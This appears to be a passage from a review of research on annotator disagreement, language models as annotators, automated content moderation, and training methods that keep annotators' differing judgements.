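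They tested the models on 1,000 random texts per dataset and on up to 200 divisive texts, where between a third and a half of annotators had chosen the less common label. When the models stated proportions, reasoning models were closer to the annotators' proportions in 62% of comparisons on the random texts but only 18% on the divisive ones. When the models gave sampled answers about the most likely label, reasoning models predicted the majority better in 62.5% of comparisons, so they seem better suited to predicting the majority label than to estimating how annotators split.

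Asking ordinary chat models to reason briefly before answering improved their estimates on divisive texts in 70% of comparisons, so writing out reasoning was not itself the problem. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the chat models' estimates for these texts differed from people's by an average of about 21 points with brief reasoning and 26 without it, compared with 25 for the reasoning models. Making the reasoning models reason for longer made little difference.

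None of these results is very good. On the divisive texts, always answering "50%" would be wrong by at most 17 points. The models had no information that the researchers had selected these texts for disagreement, but this comparison shows how often they missed a nearly even split.

The researchers read 40 examples on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's text focused on the guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the ordinary model's text discussed people's different backgrounds. This is consistent with the explanation that training on single correct answers causes the difference, but the two kinds of model differ in other ways too.

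Small classifiers trained on the annotators' proportions often, but not always, did better than the prompted models. For hate speech on random texts, the best variance correlation was 0.55 for a trained classifier and 0.46 for a language model. But for preferences between chatbot answers, the trained classifiers scored close to zero and the best language model scored 0.23.

### When the examples come from a vote

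Developers often put labelled examples in the prompt to show a model how annotators apply the labels. If those labels come from a majority vote, the examples may not follow any one annotator's rule. Suppose one annotator marks "anger" for swearing, another for complaints and a third for insults. The majority label is then "anger" only when a text contains at least two of the three. None of the annotators uses that rule, and it is harder to infer from a few dozen examples than any of theirs.

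In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested whether labels combined from several annotators lead models to ignore the examples they are given and fall back on their priors, the answers they would give by default. To estimate each model's prior, they gave it 45 examples with shuffled labels. They then gave it the same texts with the real labels, either from one annotator or from the majority, and measured how well it predicted new labels from the same source. They tested six models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, on emotion and moral judgements.

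Models usually predicted the majority's labels less well than those of most individual annotators. On average, the majority's labels ranked at the 22nd percentile of individual annotators for predictability. Real examples also improved predictions less for the majority's labels than for most individuals' labels, so the models stayed closer to their priors. Annotators who resembled the majority tended to be harder to predict, but this trend was statistically significant in only 6 of 24 comparisons, and one showed a significant trend in the opposite direction. There was no clear trend when the examples included written reasoning.

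A consistent personal rule seemed to make an annotator's labels easier to predict. One annotator marked "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure, and real examples improved predictions of that label in 11 of 12 tests. But the annotator also used the label unusually often, which could have made it easier to learn.

The evidence covers only 11 annotators, with 71–100 test texts for each group. It also doesn't show that voting is the main cause of the models' poor performance, and Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that other factors explain more of it. A small trained classifier predicted the combined labels better than any of the language models, so those labels contain a pattern that software can learn.

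### Evidence that models disagree where people do

The strongest evidence in favour of model annotators comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers, PhD students trained in political science, took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as whether a text contains moral rhetoric or negative campaigning, from each of 14 published political-science studies. They drew 100 texts for each task and labelled them, as did 13 models ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers and the models used the same codebooks, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

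On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.47–0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29–0.44 with them. The models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

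The models also tended to disagree with students on the texts that divided the students themselves. When two students agreed, the average model matched the third on 89% of texts in the higher-agreement tasks and 81% in the others. When the two disagreed, it matched the third on only 66% and 65%. With two options, the third student is then always in the majority, so the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the split texts. A fourth person might not do much better. If the share of people answering "yes" were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a new annotator would side with a two-to-one majority 60% of the time.

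Models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had split the students. Five political scientists with relevant expertise also labelled 20 texts each from two of the tasks. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% on texts where the models were most divided. The 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task, agreed with the students less than the models did.

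For one foreign-policy task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54–0.64 with the students. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the instructions were more complex. The students had already seen the texts and had written the new rules, so familiarity may explain some of their improvement. Röttger and colleagues had already found that detailed guidelines had a similar effect on people's judgements of hate speech.

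Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically treat a disagreement between a model and a person as the model's error. The evidence supports this, with some limits. The students had no practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed with each other more, which would set a higher standard for the models. GPT-5.5 helped write most of the codebooks, so their wording may have suited models, but the main findings held with the original codebooks from three other studies.

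### Why the studies seem to conflict

The choice of models cannot fully explain why these results look better than those for GoEmotions, because both studies included GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

The task explains more, since a yes-or-no question with a written rule leaves less room for different readings than a list of 28 undefined labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, models' majority votes matched those of crowd workers well on clearly defined categories but less well on satire. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the task closest to emotion labelling was identifying emotive rhetoric in parliament. The students' alpha was −0.02, no better than chance, so a model could match human agreement without understanding the task.

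Whether a model appears to match human annotators also depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no". Two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. The model would therefore pass a test of whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another, although it never gives the minority's answer. A test that compares the distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers would detect this.

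In Nakamura and colleagues' data, models disagreed with each other less than students did, mainly on the tasks where students disagreed most. On the higher-agreement tasks, two students disagreed on 13% of texts on average, and two randomly chosen models on 12%. On the lower-agreement tasks, two students disagreed on 25% and two models on 15%. Accidental errors by inexperienced annotators may explain some of that gap.

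Using several models also reveals more than repeatedly sampling one. When the researchers ran each of seven models ten times on every text, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that had split the students and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on 2% and 1%, so rerunning it is almost no help in finding disputed texts.

The studies are therefore compatible. Disagreement among several capable models can help researchers find texts that divide people, at least on tasks with clear codebooks, but it does not show how many people would take each side. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends checking models on each new task, especially subjective ones.

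### When annotators see a model's answer first

Many teams ask people to review a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The reviewers can reject any suggestion, but seeing it may influence their judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. The main experiment used 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five annotators in each condition read each quotation and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text or as highlighted options.

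The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators chose rose from 40% without suggestions to 81–87% with them, whether or not the interface disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 28–38%. Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 66–79 seconds per quotation rather than 54, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

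Showing people a model's text suggestions made that model look much more accurate, although its answers had not changed. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people had chosen independently and 0.79 against the labels they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. When people saw Llama 3.1 70B's suggestions instead, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions could also have changed the findings of a study based on the labels. Working alone, annotators assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions, they assigned it to 19, and it tied for second most common. A researcher could have mistaken the effect of the suggestions for a common view among the speakers.

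Some of these changes may have been improvements, because a person choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion draws attention to it. Annotators who saw suggestions failed the basic comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't. But GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (an F1 of 0.62) than either matched people working alone, so people who accept their suggestions may move towards an interpretation that the models share. Schroeder and colleagues warn that treating the resulting rise in agreement as a sign of quality assumes that the model's interpretation is more correct than people's.

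Experts can also drift towards a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. An earlier study of student annotators, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), is more reassuring. The students corrected many of the model's errors and were more accurate than students who saw no suggestions. They accepted a steady 68–73% of suggestions, which shows that they did not become less critical over time, but the suggestions could still have influenced them from the start.

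The effort of making corrections and people's attitudes to AI affect how carefully they check its suggestions, even when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Those who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors than sceptics, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. On a subjective task, nobody can count the missed errors, so the same habits would be harder to notice.

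## Automated moderation in use, and why systems reach different verdicts

People who review a model's suggestions can reject them. But on a social media platform, software can act on a model's verdict before anyone reviews the post, and the author may not find out until the post disappears.

### One post from policy to appeal

A post on the social network Bluesky directs a crude sexual insult at Christ and then at the reader. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave two language models this post and Bluesky's written policy. Google's Gemma 4 labelled the post "intolerance", citing the attack on Christian sentiment, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled it "rude", citing the crude wording.

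An automated system starts from the platform's written policy. The researchers counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and about 26,000 in Meta's, but a longer policy does not settle a case that fits two labels. A model then gives the post a score, such as 0.5 for hate, and the platform compares the score with a cut-off. If the score is above it, the platform removes the post, hides it behind a warning or shows it to fewer people. The author can then appeal.

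The cut-off turns a disputed judgement into a fixed rule, and appeals may reverse few of the resulting removals. Suppose the system removes 1,000 similar posts that score above the cut-off, although 40% of human reviewers would leave any one of them up. If users appeal 5% of the removals and a randomly chosen reviewer decides each case, about 20 posts return. If reviewers had judged all 1,000 posts instead, about 400 would have stayed up.

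The fixed rule treats people who write the same thing alike, which the reviewers would not, but its verdicts depend on where somebody set the cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inferred from test results that OpenAI's moderation service flags text scoring above about 0.40 and that Mistral's flags text scoring above 0.629. The two services score text differently, so these cut-offs are not directly comparable. But a platform that raised its cut-off from 0.40 to 0.629 would reverse its verdict on every post that scored in between.

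### Seven systems on the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes tested how much the verdict depends on the system. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, an ending that incited hostility or harm. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to about 1.34 million.

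They ran the sentences through the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose language models. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. The table gives average scores for two of the groups.

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
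| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

All six systems with both figures scored abuse of Christians higher, but the difference was 0.03 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's. Written policy may explain some of this. OpenAI's definition of hate, as Chance and Chang quote it, lists religion but not political opinion as a protected characteristic. Across all the groups, scores were higher and more consistent for those defined by race, gender or sexual orientation, which most hate speech rules cover, than for those defined by education or special interests. A low score for abuse of "woke people" can therefore reflect a company's decision about whom its hate speech rule protects.

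The averages do not show how many verdicts differed. OpenAI's average for "woke people" was 0.417, so with a cut-off of about 0.40, its service could have flagged anywhere from 3% of the sentences to all of them. Mistral's average of 0.943 implies that its service flagged at least about 85%. The two services could therefore have agreed on nearly every sentence or on very few.

The positive statements give firmer evidence. For positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Given these scores, at most 7.5% of the statements can have reached OpenAI's cut-off, and at least 97% must have passed Mistral's. The two services therefore gave opposite verdicts on at least 89% of the statements, however differently they scale their scores.

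Both verdicts are defensible, because a compliment to Klan members can count as praise for a hate group or as a sentence that attacks nobody. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that Mistral's service relies mainly on which group a sentence mentions, and OpenAI's on what the sentence expresses about it. Systems split similarly on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142.

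The general-purpose models gave both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, so the researchers could estimate the score at which each model switched from no to yes. This point varied by group, unlike the two services' cut-offs. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. For Claude and GPT-4o, it was close to zero for the most severe slurs. Those last estimates are rough because the models flagged almost everything containing such words, leaving few unflagged sentences to compare.

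### Limits of the comparison

Real posts rarely look like these sentences, which contain no sarcasm, quotation or conversation. The scores also measure different things. Perspective estimates toxicity, the two moderation services report their confidence that a text is prohibited, and the general-purpose models rated hatefulness on a numerical scale. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs. All the language models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them.

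The researchers also gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see each model's own standard. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed that people, too, disagree a great deal when they have no definition.

No people rated the sentences, so the study cannot show whether the seven systems differ more than seven people would. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' university, describes a comparison with human judgements as work in progress.

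### Newer models with a full policy

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on real posts, though their study is not a replication. Two members of the research team labelled each of 4,000 Bluesky posts, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The models then labelled the same posts, sometimes with only a short description of each label and sometimes with a detailed policy. On randomly chosen posts, the detailed policy roughly halved the share that the models flagged and brought their labels closer to the human ones.

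Models mostly agreed when given the full policy. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an agreement score (Gwet's AC1) of 0.78, and they agreed more on the other posts. The variation that Fasching and Lelkes found would therefore probably shrink if every system followed the same detailed rules.

Moderation systems can reach different verdicts even when they apply the same policy. On 1,000 random posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found 58% of the posts that people judged unsafe, with a precision (the share of flagged posts that people also judged unsafe) of 0.31. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67%, with a precision of 0.55. These figures imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50% more posts. The comparison rests on few unsafe posts, because people judged only 2.7% of the sample unsafe.

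Two of the researchers also reviewed the already moderated posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed. They judged which model had made the better decision, or chose both or neither, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.27). When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. For these posts, Gemma 4 more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it.

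This is the closest substitute for the missing human panel. The models' disagreement on these posts seems to reflect a real choice between interpretations, although two judges from the research team are a very small panel.

The choice of system mattered even more for reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found that WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use in their collection. Its designers built it to screen chatbot conversations, so it may suit social media posts poorly. ShieldGemma and GPT-4o recognised many of the same uses as reclaimed. Chance and Chang conclude that what happens to such a post depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which supplier it uses.

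### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can be about equally accurate overall but give conflicting verdicts on individual items, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each match the gold labels on 900 of 1,000 posts. They agree on every post if they make the same 100 errors, but give opposite verdicts on 200 posts if their errors never overlap. In general, two models with an error rate of e can disagree on a share of items up to 2e.

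The platform can't choose between the models on accuracy, but its choice decides what happens to those 200 posts. People probably disagree about many of them, since their gold labels could easily have gone the other way. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez and colleagues showed that such conflicts can arise just from the random numbers used to start a model's training.

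In a recent example, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both had an F1 of 0.92 on the posts Bluesky had moderated, yet they sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. Fasching and Lelkes's results are a less clear example, because their sentences had no gold labels and nobody established that the seven systems were equally accurate.

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce the variation. This would make a verdict depend less on one supplier, but if the models decide by majority vote, a reading that only one in five gives would be lost, as already happens when annotators vote.

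### One model on many platforms

If many platforms adopt the same model, their verdicts become more consistent, but a person whose post one platform removes may find that every other platform removes it too. Suppose five platforms each remove 40% of a certain kind of contested post. If their systems decide independently, the chance that all five remove a particular post is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five use the same model, policy and cut-off, the chance is 40%. The average number of removals per post is two in both cases, but in the second case some opinions are kept off all five platforms.

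There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. One tool can spread widely, as Perspective did when several prominent platforms used it. Google is now retiring Perspective, and language models are taking its place. In a 2025 joint declaration quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, experts from the United Nations and three regional organisations warn that AI moderation risks "homogenisation of expression".

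Platforms could reduce the risk by giving a shared model their own policies, but not every model adapts well. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, on posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and governments. Human annotators had judged all these posts safe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of them under its own rules and 4.5% under Bluesky's. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it came from, flagged 2% under Bluesky's rules. A platform that uses a specialised model may therefore end up applying some of the developer's standards as well as its own.

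### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside moderation companies. It said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

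The change has apparently been quick. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The same report said AI would handle more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

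Employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, published on 25 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. Some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and users find it harder to get errors corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that people can appeal.

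Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes, 90 of them in widely used languages and 10 in others. If AI cut the first number by a fifth, to 72, and raised the second by half, to 15, the total would fall 13%, to 87. An overall average therefore can't show whether errors rose in particular languages. The employees' accounts can't show this either, because they include neither the current error rate nor the earlier rate for human reviewers.

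Automated moderation is likely to have problems in less widely used languages. In July, EFF cited a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan annotators disagreed widely even with detailed guidelines, so hiring more speakers would make the labels more representative but would not necessarily make annotators agree.

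### What counts as a mistake

To count mistakes, a company needs a correct verdict for each post. Meta's statement did not explain where those verdicts came from. If they come from a second reviewer, a system can appear to make fewer mistakes than people by always giving the answer most reviewers would give.

Suppose a share s of reviewers would give the majority verdict on a post. Two randomly chosen reviewers disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), while a model that always gives the majority verdict disagrees with a reviewer with probability 1 − s. The model's apparent reduction in mistakes is therefore

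1 − (1 − s) / (2s(1 − s)) = 1 − 1/(2s)

A split of about 57 to 43 is enough to produce a 13% reduction. If Meta's experts instead judged each case carefully against the written policy, the 13% may be a real improvement in applying that policy, though people could still dispute the policy itself.

Meta's other published figures have similar problems. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. That is a share of everything posted, so it does not show what proportion of removals were wrong. At that rate, there could still be nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

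The same report shows how a change in reviewers' judgement can look like a change in content. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. Meta plans to use AI for these measurements too. If the models that measure violations share a bias with the models that remove them, that bias will not show up in the statistics.

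*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a system's weaknesses. Meta could address this by reporting separate error rates for posts its reviewers agree on and posts they disagree on, and for each language.

The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, have asked for more of this information. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the March plan's potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of moderators to disturbing material. But they urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

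On 1 October, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation to prepare guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders should audit them. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system, so it may be able to assess claims that the public cannot check.

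The consultation also concerns harmful posts that systems miss. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing outside Auschwitz with the caption "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who does not know the code could think the caption is harmless.

### Explanations and appeals in the European Union

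The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some protection against verdicts they consider wrong. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give its author specific reasons, including the rule it applied and whether it used automation. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to offer a free internal appeal for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise appeal decisions, which cannot rest on automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, although its decision is not binding. Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates, which again raises the question of what counts as an error.

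Language models can easily write reasons for a verdict, but those reasons may not explain it. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses to the prompt, models repeated words from the definitions in their explanations for both verdicts. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A user could therefore receive an explanation that quotes the right rule without learning why their post was judged to break it.

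EFF recommends that every platform let authors appeal to a person and add context that the model lacked. When a post divides reviewers, the outcome still depends on who handles the appeal. The Act requires human supervision, but a platform can still show reviewers the model's verdict and reasons before they read the post. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers who start from the model's verdict may be less likely to overturn it than those who read the post first.

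## Methods that keep disagreement in the data and in the scores

Combining annotators' labels by vote before training removes their disagreement from the data, and a successful appeal against one of the model's decisions does not restore it. Supporters of perspectivism argue that datasets and models should keep annotators' differing judgements instead of reducing them to one answer. Some methods record only how many annotators disagreed, while others also record who they were.

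| Method | What goes in | What it predicts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Texts and vote shares | The share of people who would choose each label | Loses track of who disagreed |
| One output per annotator | Texts and each person's labels | Each known annotator's label | Many labels from every annotator |
| Annotator embeddings | Texts and each person's labels | Each known annotator's label | Some labels from every annotator |
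| Jury learning | The same, plus personal traits | The verdict of a chosen jury | Personal data |
| Agreement-based clustering | Texts, labels and anonymous ID numbers | One label per cluster of annotators | Hides disagreement within clusters |
| NUTMEG | Labels and group membership | One label per group, and each person's reliability | Many labels from small groups |

### From vote shares to individual annotators

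To train on soft labels, a developer replaces the gold label with the vote. If three of five annotators call a comment offensive, the target is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". Training keeps the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, called cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p_k log q_k

where p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k and q_k is the classifier's probability for it. This takes about as much computing as ordinary training. A developer can also keep the gold label as the main target and add the vote shares as a second one. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2021 study by Fornaciari and colleagues that did this to make a model less overconfident on ambiguous texts.

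A soft label looks the same whether a comment splits annotators by gender or at random. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who disagreed by giving a classifier one output per annotator. During training, the system ignores an annotator's output on texts that person did not label. For a new text, it predicts every annotator's label, and the developer can count the predictions for each label. Orlikowski and colleagues later used this design as their baseline.

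Davani and colleagues tested a single model with one output per annotator on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The majority vote of the model's outputs matched the annotators' majority with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label classifier. Eighteen separate classifiers took 158 minutes and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. Davani and colleagues suggest that majority labels are inconsistent, since two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels if different people judged them.

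The method brought no clear gain on GoEmotions. Twenty-nine of its 82 annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and each emotion was rare. When the researchers kept only the other 53, the new method did better on four of six emotions, but the average F1 was 45.3 for both methods. Many crowdsourced datasets have far fewer labels per person; Kumar and colleagues' collection has about 20.

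On the Gab posts, the spread of the predicted votes tracked the annotators' disagreement better than the usual measures of a classifier's uncertainty. But a simpler model trained only to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so a platform that only wants to find contested posts doesn't need an output for every annotator. The predicted votes can also be split when the annotators agreed. Every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hateful, but only 8 of the model's 18 outputs predicted that label.

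Giving each annotator a separate output is hard to scale to thousands of annotators with few labels each. Embedding models instead represent each annotator as a short list of numbers, learned from that person's labels, and feed it into one shared predictor along with the text. People who label alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's. It still needs some labels from each person whose judgement it predicts.

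### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used such embeddings to let developers choose whose judgement a classifier follows. They trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings to predict the rating, from 0 to 4, that each annotator would give a new comment. Its inputs are the comment, the annotator's identity and traits such as gender, race and politics.

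A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system draws many juries with this makeup from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. The median reduces the effect of bad predictions for a few jurors, but not of an error that affects most of them.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody. A version given annotators' traits but not their identities was off by 0.81, so traits alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

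The researchers also asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors in these designs was 2.9 times the share in the original dataset, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts. The choice of whose labels a classifier follows therefore affects its decisions in practice, but the comparison does not establish that the changed verdicts were better.

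### Grouping annotators by how they label

Many datasets identify annotators only by number. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose grouping annotators by their labels alone. For every pair of annotators, they calculate an agreement score, such as Cohen's kappa, on the items both have labelled. They treat 1 minus this score as a distance and use a standard algorithm to cluster annotators who are close together. Each cluster's label for an item is its majority vote, and a classifier learns one output per cluster.

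A classifier can be trained with one output per cluster of annotators instead of one per annotator. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets labelled for sentiment, one of the 11 annotators had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Grouping them into three clusters gave the classifier more examples per output than 11 separate outputs would have. The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but only 15 had enough annotators for clustering to differ from treating each person separately. One output per cluster beat one output per annotator on 11 of those 15 datasets, and beat training on majority labels on all 15.

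Some of the largest gains over majority labels are misleading, because the majority-label classifier seems to have learned nothing useful on three of the datasets. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, it scored 23.5 and the clustered classifier scored 62.5, but calling every tweet negative would score about 23.7 (scores are F1 averaged over the labels). Its scores on Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech are also almost exactly what always giving the most common label would score. On the other 12 datasets, the median gain was about 4 points.

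Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority-vote labels. Their results therefore support clustering as a way to predict the majority, but do not show whether the clusters represent minority views accurately. Clustering still drops an annotator's label from the training data when the rest of their cluster outvotes them.

### Separating group differences from careless labels

None of these methods tries to remove careless answers, so the models can learn mistakes as if they were opinions. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, deal with this before training. Their statistical model assumes that each group of annotators has its own true answer to each item, and that annotators sometimes fail to give it:

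label = T_ik with probability θ_j, otherwise a draw from ξ_j

NUTMEG estimates three things from the labels: T_ik, group k's answer to item i; θ_j, how often annotator j answers carefully; and ξ_j, j's habits when careless, such as always choosing the first option. It attributes disagreement to a group difference when members of a group usually agree with one another but differ from everyone else on a post, and to carelessness when one person's labels match nobody else's.

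The researchers tested NUTMEG on artificial data, in which they knew which annotators were careless. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true answer for everybody. But recovering a small group's answers takes many labels per item. When a group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers 92% of the time. For a group of 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few to match that. With five labels per item, more than half of the items would have no label from such a group.

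Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's group labels matched each group's real politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on everyone's raw labels. The test was demanding because its annotators had labelled none of the training data. The methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness ratings, which Ivey and colleagues interpret as a sign that the groups in that dataset did not disagree systematically.

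One weakness of NUTMEG is that it assumes each group has a single answer. If the groups were men and women, it would treat a woman who consistently reads posts differently from most women as a careless annotator. This could happen often, because Orlikowski et al. and Homan et al. both found that individuals matter much more than their demographic groups.

### Scoring a model against a split vote

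A model that preserves disagreement gets no credit for it on an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 over whether a comment is toxic. One model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60. Both return "toxic", so they have the same accuracy. Their cross-entropies differ:

−(0.6 log 0.99 + 0.4 log 0.01) = 1.85

−(0.6 log 0.60 + 0.4 log 0.40) = 0.67

Lower cross-entropy is better, so it favours the model that predicts the split. But a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this comment and 0 on a unanimous one, so every model looks worse on a dataset with more disagreement.

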